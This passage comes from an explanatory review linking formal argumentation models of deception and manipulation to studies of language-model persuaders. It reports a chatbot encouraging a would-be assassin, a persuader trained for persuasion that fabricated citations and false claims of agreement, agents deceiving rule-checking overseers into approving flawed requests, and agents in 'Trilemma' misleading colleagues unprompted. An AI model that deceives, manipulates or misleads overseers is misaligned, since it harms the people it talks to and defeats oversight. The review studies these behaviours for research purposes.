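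In two cases, an honest persuader lost every dialogue, but a dishonest one won some by exposing the target's dishonesty. She had more arguments to offer, so she had more chances to expose it. In one of these cases, she won 22 of about 1,100 dialogues (2%) this way. The simulation counted every possible dialogue equally, so it can't show how well a persuader would do if she chose carefully when to be dishonest.

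### Detection when agents see different attacks

When Bob hears C, he immediately recognises that D attacks it. Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito drop the assumption that an agent sees every attack among the arguments it knows in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019). In their model, speakers announce attacks as well as arguments, and some announced attacks may be false. They credit Takahashi and Yokohama with relaxing this assumption earlier, but in the 2016 definitions an agent who hears an argument also learns every attack between it and the arguments that agent already has.

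One example comes from the party game Mafia. A killer, a detective and a civilian remain, and two players can hang the third by both choosing them. The detective knows everybody's role, but the civilian knows only his own. The civilian guesses that the detective is the killer. She replies that she is the detective and names the real killer. The killer then claims that he is the detective and that she is the killer.

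Arisaka and colleagues use the game to criticise a method that Chiaki Sakama published in 2012, which looks for speakers who contradict themselves. It finds a speaker deceptive if an odd number of attacks connects two arguments that the speaker has presented as acceptable, and every argument along the way came from the same speaker. This goes wrong in both directions:

- Suppose the civilian changes his mind after hearing the detective and accuses the killer instead. His two guesses attack each other, so the method finds him deceptive, although he only responded to new information.
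- The killer's two claims support the same story and don't attack each other, so the method misses his deception.

A false attack can also hide a real contradiction. Suppose a speaker has defended x, knowing that y defeats it, and must now admit y. He falsely claims that x also attacks y. The two arguments then look like equally tenable alternatives, and he seems to have changed his mind as innocently as the civilian did.

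Arisaka and colleagues therefore have the detector give priority to facts. If she knows that the speaker knows a certain argument to be true, she disregards or reverses any attack on it from an argument without that status. The detective checks the killer's announcement as follows:

1. She works out which arguments he presents as acceptable. They include "I am the detective" and "she is the killer".
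2. She works out which arguments he must really accept, given that he knows his own role. They include "I am the killer".
3. She considers only the two arguments he has just announced. He presents both as acceptable, but he really accepts neither.
4. The two results have nothing in common, so she finds him dishonest.

If the results overlap, the detector can't be certain of deception. She judges the speaker honest only if the results match exactly and she already knows that everything announced is true. Otherwise her verdict is "?". The civilian would reach this verdict about the killer because he has no facts about the killer's role.

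### Trust after a verdict

The verdicts are used to update a number that represents how far one agent trusts another. This number may fall but can't rise after a verdict of "dishonest", may rise but can't fall after "honest", and stays the same after "?". Arisaka and colleagues don't specify the size of the changes. They don't use trust to detect dishonesty, so a bad reputation can't count as evidence of a new lie.

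Trust matters when two speakers contradict each other and the hearer has no facts to decide between them. At the end of the game, the civilian can accept either the detective's story or the killer's. If earlier games have led him to trust the killer more, he accepts the killer's story and helps hang the detective.

These rules make it hard to earn trust. The detector judges an announcement "honest" only if she already knows it is true, so a speaker can't gain trust by telling her something new, and a sincere guess gets only "?". A speaker can also avoid being judged dishonest by being vague. Arisaka and colleagues note that the killer could give a vague answer that exploits the possibility that the detective is bluffing. Nobody could find him dishonest, and he would keep his reputation for the next game.

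### Testing a dialogue for manipulation

Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) look for manipulation, whereas the earlier tests look for dishonest arguments. Their three-page abstract, *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, starts with a graph of attacks and supports in which every argument has a strength between 0 and 1. Each agent has a set of beliefs about the arguments, attacks and supports. Before calculating an argument's strength for an agent, they remove any attack or support that the agent disbelieves.

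Beliefs change from one step to the next by two main rules. An agent who believes p, believes that p supports q, and sees no attack on q will believe q. An agent who believes p, believes that p attacks q, and sees no support for q will disbelieve q. Other beliefs normally stay as they are.

A dialogue counts as successful manipulation if it meets three conditions for some argument q:

- *Belief change*: the strength of q for the target crosses a threshold, so that the target moves from disbelief to belief or the reverse.
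- *Intent*: the persuader believes in advance that the target will come to have this belief.
- *Concealment*: the persuader gives an argument that affects q through at least one other argument, and the target sees no direct link between it and q.

The example is a real case. A man told a chatbot that he thought his purpose was to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II (P), and later received a nine-year sentence for the attempt. The chatbot called this wise (W), which supports P. He asked why, and in the model, his question (Q) attacks W. The chatbot answered that he was well trained (T), which attacks Q. Every argument starts with a score of 0.3, which is also the threshold.

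| Step | What happens | Strength of P for the man | Does he believe W? | How the model classifies the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | He states his purpose | 0.2 | no | lie |
| 1 | The chatbot calls it wise | 0.2 | yes | lie |
| 2 | He asks why | 0.8 | yes | truthful |
| 3 | The chatbot mentions his training | 0.4 | no | bluff |
| 4 | The dialogue closes | 0.8 | yes | – |

Under the model, the chatbot successfully manipulated him about W, because he went from disbelieving W at step 3 to believing it at step 4, the chatbot expected this, and T affects W only through Q.

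Much of this result comes from beliefs the modeller entered. The man's opening statement counts as a lie only because the example assumes that he didn't yet believe it. The two rules also don't produce his renewed belief in W, which the example just lists. They make him disbelieve Q after he hears T, but he would need a support for W to believe W again, and there isn't one. Brännström and colleagues leave rules for indirect attack and defence to future work. They also don't specify the function that produced the strengths, so a reader can't recalculate them.

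The definition of concealment is also too broad. The adviser's argument about yoga affected Nadia's decision only through her worry about stress, just as T affected W only through Q. If Nadia saw no direct link and her belief crossed the threshold as the adviser expected, the adviser's honest answer would count as successful manipulation. The same is true of almost any reply to an objection.

### Inferring intent from a transcript

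Brännström and colleagues treat the arguments in a dialogue as observable and the agents' beliefs as unobservable. Someone must therefore supply the beliefs, including the one that represents intent, before their test can produce a result. That belief is also weak evidence of intent, because a persuader can foresee an effect without aiming at it.

Takahashi and Yokohama's example shows why a speaker's words alone aren't enough to tell whether she is being dishonest. When Alice defended herself with C and then E, both excuses were dishonest because she knew that F defeated E. If she had never heard of F, E would have been in for her, D out and C in, so both excuses would have been honest. She would have said the same things in either case, and Bob would have cleared her.

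To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs evidence of what Alice knew, such as a message in which she mentioned F to somebody else. The detective had this kind of evidence about the killer. Many transcripts from the same speaker could also help. Innocent mistakes should sometimes damage the speaker's own case, so a speaker whose errors always favour the persuasion goal deserves more suspicion.

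Dishonesty is easier to detect if the investigator can inspect the persuader. Sarkadi (2020), in *Argumentation-based Dialogue Games for Modelling Deception*, recommends dialogue games for modelling deceptive machines because they represent an agent's knowledge, possible statements and reasoning about other minds in a form that people can explain. If a program stores its arguments in such a form, an auditor can, without making predictions, label the program's own framework as it stood at each statement and check whether the argument it gave was "in". A failed check would show that the program offered an argument it didn't accept. To find out whether it meant to mislead, the auditor would also have to examine its goal and what it expected the target to conclude.

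## Language models tested against formal models of persuasion

Researchers study what a language model says and how people respond, because the model doesn't store its arguments or its model of the target in a list that an auditor could label. Their experiments bear on whether a speaker who wins under formal dialogue rules also strikes people as persuasive, and whether a language model persuades better when it works from an explicit account of the target's beliefs.

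### Winning under the rules and sounding persuasive

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built PERSUASIO, a platform that runs free-text debates under Prakken's dialogue rules. Debaters write up to five sentences a turn. A language model classifies each sentence as a move, such as a claim or a concession, and updates the speaker's commitments. A debater loses by retracting their own opening claim or conceding the opponent's. A debate is a draw if it is undecided after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person takes part.

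Thirteen computer science students and nine versions of language models debated government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, each from an assigned left-wing or right-wing position. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each had three versions: a basic one, one that divided the work of composing a reply among several agents, and one that also retrieved material from a database of political arguments. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between students.

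Robinson and colleagues ranked the 22 debaters in two ways. The logical ranking used wins, losses and draws. For the subjective ranking, 3,234 people recruited online compared short excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, which produced 9,702 judgements. Both rankings used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ such that

probability that i beats j = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

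| Debater | Subjective rank | Logical rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with several agents and retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 with several agents and retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The nine models took the top nine places in the subjective ranking. A student came first in the logical ranking, where the top ten contained five students and five models according to the paper's table, although its text gives the number of students as six. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models rank highest in perceived persuasiveness but fall sharply in the logical ranking, while humans show the opposite pattern.

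Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The models' average logical rank is 8, compared with about 14 for the students, and every model ranks above eight of the thirteen students. The two rankings disagree on the order of 38% of all pairs of debaters, whereas unrelated rankings would disagree on about half. Robinson and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and report no significance tests.

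The logical ranking may also be a poor measure of logical ability. Each model, rather than a neutral judge, decides whether it has made a losing concession or retraction, so a model that refuses to concede can avoid defeat however weak its arguments are. The basic Mistral model, which came second, never debated a person.

The subjective ranking is based on readers' judgments of which speaker sounded more persuasive. The experiment suggests that impressing an audience and holding out in a debate are partly separate skills, but it did not measure whether the readers or the debaters changed their minds.

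### Training a persuader to anticipate objections

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others *theory of mind*. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained a small language model to persuade with the help of two components that represent the target's mind:

- The *counterclaim predictor* prompts the persuader to list three claims that the target might hold against the persuasion goal.
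- The *attitude predictor* estimates from the conversation so far how strongly the target agrees with each of these claims, on a five-point scale. It consists of a text encoder, which turns the conversation and the claim into lists of numbers, and a small neural network trained to predict the target's answers.

The persuader receives this information in its prompt and learns to use it by reinforcement learning. Suppose the target's agreement with the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from S to S′ after an argument. The main reward is then

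(S′ − S) / (1 − S)

which is the share of the remaining disagreement that the argument removed. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 1/3, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 earns 1/2. Without this training, the same information barely helped the model and sometimes made it worse.

Han and colleagues tested ToMAP on three sets of controversial claims, with three other language models as targets. The table gives the average rise in agreement on a 100-point scale after each side had spoken three times.

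| Persuader | Average rise |
|---|---|
| The same small model, untrained | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 |
| The small model, trained without the two components | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 17.3 |
| ToMAP | 17.5 |

ToMAP matched much larger models with only 3 billion parameters. It was more persuasive than a model given ordinary training when the target was Qwen, which it had trained against, or Phi-4, but less persuasive with Llama on all three sets of claims. With Phi-4, it was only slightly more persuasive than the untrained model.

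A further test changed what the persuader knew about the target. The following averages are for Qwen.

| Information about the target | Average rise |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Counterclaims only | 11.9 |
| Counterclaims with random attitudes | 17.8 |
| Counterclaims, with the target always shown as fully agreeing with them | 18.1 |
| Counterclaims with predicted attitudes (ToMAP) | 19.2 |
| Counterclaims with the target's actual attitudes | 19.1 |

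Han and colleagues conclude that the attitude predictor is crucial, but the trained persuader used in all of the last four rows did almost as well with random attitudes as with real ones. Most of its advantage therefore can't come from knowing what this particular target thinks. Perhaps training with attitudes taught it to argue better in general, since it rebutted objections in advance more often than the untrained model did. The persuaders in the top two rows were trained separately, so we can't determine the explanation from the table.

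The reward also doesn't depend on whether the persuader's claims are true. In early experiments, the persuader claimed that the target already agreed and cited scientific papers that didn't exist. Han and colleagues reduced this behavior by changing the prompts and the reward, but they describe these changes as heuristic solutions rather than fundamental safeguards. A persuader trained to win agreement would need a separate constraint on what it asserts.

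### A game that requires a model of the target

In ToMAP's conversations, a good general argument can succeed whatever the target believes. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which such an argument usually fails. The target chooses one of three policy proposals, and the persuader wants the target to choose A. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

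The target initially prefers C but would prefer B if it knew all nine facts. To get the target to choose A, the persuader must therefore disclose two particular facts and withhold two others. In one game, the persuader says that A speeds up development, which the target wants, and that C reduces safety. The target switches to A. If the persuader then adds that B increases both speed and trust, the target switches to B. Yokohama and Takahashi call this kind of remark fatal.

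A persuader who discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result reaches its maximum of 7.5% when n is 6.

In the *revealed* condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader has to ask or guess. Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, against three kinds of target:

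- a program with assigned values, which answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and chooses strictly by its values
- people with assigned values, who earn a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values
- people with their own values, which the researchers estimate from a survey

| Target | Condition | Success of human persuaders | Success of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 29% | 6% |
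| Program | revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | revealed | 54% | 94% |

When persuading the program, o3 could work out what to disclose once it had a model of the target, but it failed to build one itself. In the hidden condition, it asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. Moore and colleagues interpret this as a lack of planning with theory of mind, but acknowledge that generally poor multi-step planning or the program's unhelpful replies could also explain the failure.

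With human targets in the hidden condition, o3 averaged less than one question per game and still succeeded about half the time. To see why, Moore and colleagues worked out how the program would have responded to the same disclosures. When the human targets had been assigned values, the hidden-condition conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

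Several differences between people and the program may account for this. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people could switch to please the persuader. People also volunteered information, and o3 could try to change what people valued, as when it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Confusion is a less likely explanation, at least for people with assigned values, because they almost never made a choice that was worse for them than the program's would have been.

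A ready-made model of the target clearly helped o3 against a strict reasoner, but the evidence that it helped with people is weak. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in each experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. With human targets, o3's improvement from 43% to 94% is no longer significant when the researchers relax the exclusions, and the 94% figure is based on 18 games. Its lead over human persuaders with these targets is significant only in the revealed condition.

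The game also can't measure how well an honest agent would persuade. In the revealed condition, the persuader can work out that B suits the target best, so winning means leading the target to a false conclusion about A. An agent that refused to do this would have to mention B's advantages, and would then lose against the program.

### Tracing beliefs message by message

Both of these studies measure a persuader's success by the target's final position. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks how people's positions change during a conversation. Participants talked to GPT-5 and rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. In 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid, the targets formed two groups, which an overall average would have hidden.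 One group of 44 moved by about 4 points on average. The other 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back.

The researchers then built a simulated target around a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are beliefs and whose arrows show how beliefs affect one another's probabilities. A language model proposes four beliefs related to the claim. Another model estimates how likely an American adult is to hold each combination of them, and these estimates supply the network's probabilities.

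When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments. It scores how relevant each argument is to each belief and how far the argument favours the persuader's goal. It also scores the use of logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility, which determines the argument's force for this particular target. The network then calculates

f = relevance × force / 3 and u = 2(p − 0.5)

where p, from 0 to 1, is how far the argument favours the goal. If u is positive, the network multiplies the probability of every situation in which the belief is true by 1 + fu. If u is negative, it divides by 1 + f|u| instead. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Finally, a language model writes the target's reply.

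In this made-up example, g is the claim about social media and b is the belief that short videos shorten people's attention spans. An argument for b has f = 0.5 and p = 0.9, so u is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4.

| Situation | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and g both true | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| only b true | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| only g true | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
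| neither true | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Belief in b rises from 0.50 to 0.58, and belief in g rises from 0.40 to 0.43 although g does not appear in the argument. Unlike an announcement in Kooi's logic, the argument doesn't delete any situation. But a situation with probability 0 stays at 0 after multiplication, so a target who is certain that b is false still can't change their mind.

Moore and colleagues compared this simulated Bayesian target with two ordinary language models playing the same role, one of which had a description of the network in its prompt. A language model rated how human each conversation looked, giving the Bayesian target 81 out of 100, real people 80, and the two ordinary models 65 and 64. This evidence is indirect because the model's ratings may be inaccurate.

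A more direct test started each simulated target from a real person's beliefs about social media and compared where the two ended up.

| Prediction from | Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Bayesian target | 0.143 |
| Language model with the network in its prompt | 0.145 |
| Ordinary language model | 0.145 |
| Another person with similar initial beliefs | 0.151 |

The differences are tiny and come from a single claim, so Moore and colleagues treat them as a pilot result. The network has not yet been shown to predict people better than a language model does.

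The simulated targets differed in how easily a poor persuader moved them. One persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Both ordinary models moved further in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments, while the Bayesian target moved less. Of six persuaders, this one ranked first or second with the ordinary models and last with the Bayesian target. Nobody tested it on people, but most would presumably resist it. ToMAP's gains might therefore not carry over to people, since all its targets were language models.

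Tracing related beliefs could also help an honest persuader notice when a remark would cause a false belief. But with only about three or four related beliefs per claim, the network would miss most misunderstandings. The conversations with GPT-5 don't show how persuasive an honest agent would be, because its instructions allowed it to lie.

### How much deception adds

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, separated honest from dishonest methods in conversations between language-model agents. In three of their five settings, the target is an overseer who checks a request against written rules. For example, a programmer submits code with a security weakness to a reviewer. Every request contains grounds for rejection. The researchers told the persuader to use one of three methods:

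- *persuasion*, which relies on arguments and framing without lies or threats
- *deception*, which introduces false information
- *coercion*, which threatens or imposes costs

Bonnet and colleagues' logic counts deception as a kind of persuasion, whereas this study treats the two as alternatives and can therefore compare them. Telling the persuader to deceive raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points, compared with about 19 for telling it to persuade and about 6 for telling it to coerce. Part of each increase may come from persistence, because these persuaders could continue after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision. All three methods had this advantage, so it doesn't by itself explain why deception did best.

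The gap of about 12 points between deception and persuasion roughly estimates how much less effective a persuader would be in these settings if false statements were banned. It doesn't measure the effect of stricter honesty, because the automatic graders looked for statements that the documents contradicted, so a half-truth could pass. An agent that refused to offer arguments it took to be defeated might not have defended many of these requests, since the rules gave grounds for rejecting them.

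Even persuasion without lies led overseers to approve requests they would otherwise have rejected, so a rule against lying only partly protects them. Because the agents were told to persuade, the results show that they can do it but not whether they would choose to.

### Misleading others without being told to

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) did not instruct their agents to deceive. In a simulated company, four employees have their personal agents divide up some work. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, must take different tasks, and one of the tasks is with Bob. Private messages show that both women refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment and want to keep this confidential. Another agent keeps asking what the real obstacle is.

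Alice's agent can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, ask for the other task without explaining why, or give in and accept Bob. The last two options are honest and protect her secret, but asking without explaining may leave the work unassigned, and accepting Bob means Alice doesn't get what she wants.

In tests of seven open-weight models, 135 of 140 agents tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 107 (79%) misled the others. Some made false claims, for example that Alice was well suited to the other task, although she had told a colleague that she was unprepared for it. Others presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason, which Taraz and colleagues call *misdirection*. Misdirection resembles the half-truths that Sakama and colleagues define, but it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Taraz and colleagues left intention out because a model's written reasoning doesn't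 always reflect how it reached its answer.

Agents revealed the preference about Bob in 71% of cases when their instructions didn't mention confidentiality, in 29% with a moderate confidentiality instruction and in 1% with a strong one. An instruction to be honest may be harder to follow than one to keep a secret, because the agent must compare each statement with what it believes and with what the listener will conclude, rather than just avoid certain subjects.

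That comparison can go wrong because, in their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and still decided that the claim wasn't false. In the logics, a speaker's beliefs are given before the speaker says anything. An agent that convinces itself of whatever is convenient could obey the rule "assert only what you believe" and still mislead people.

A built-in constraint would therefore be safer if it didn't rely on the agent's judgment. Taraz and colleagues identified false claims by comparing them with the messages and calendars the agent had read, and a separate program could make the same comparison before a message is sent. This check would catch the claim that Alice suits the other task, but it would miss misdirection, where each statement is true, unless the program also had access to the agent's reason for seeking that task.
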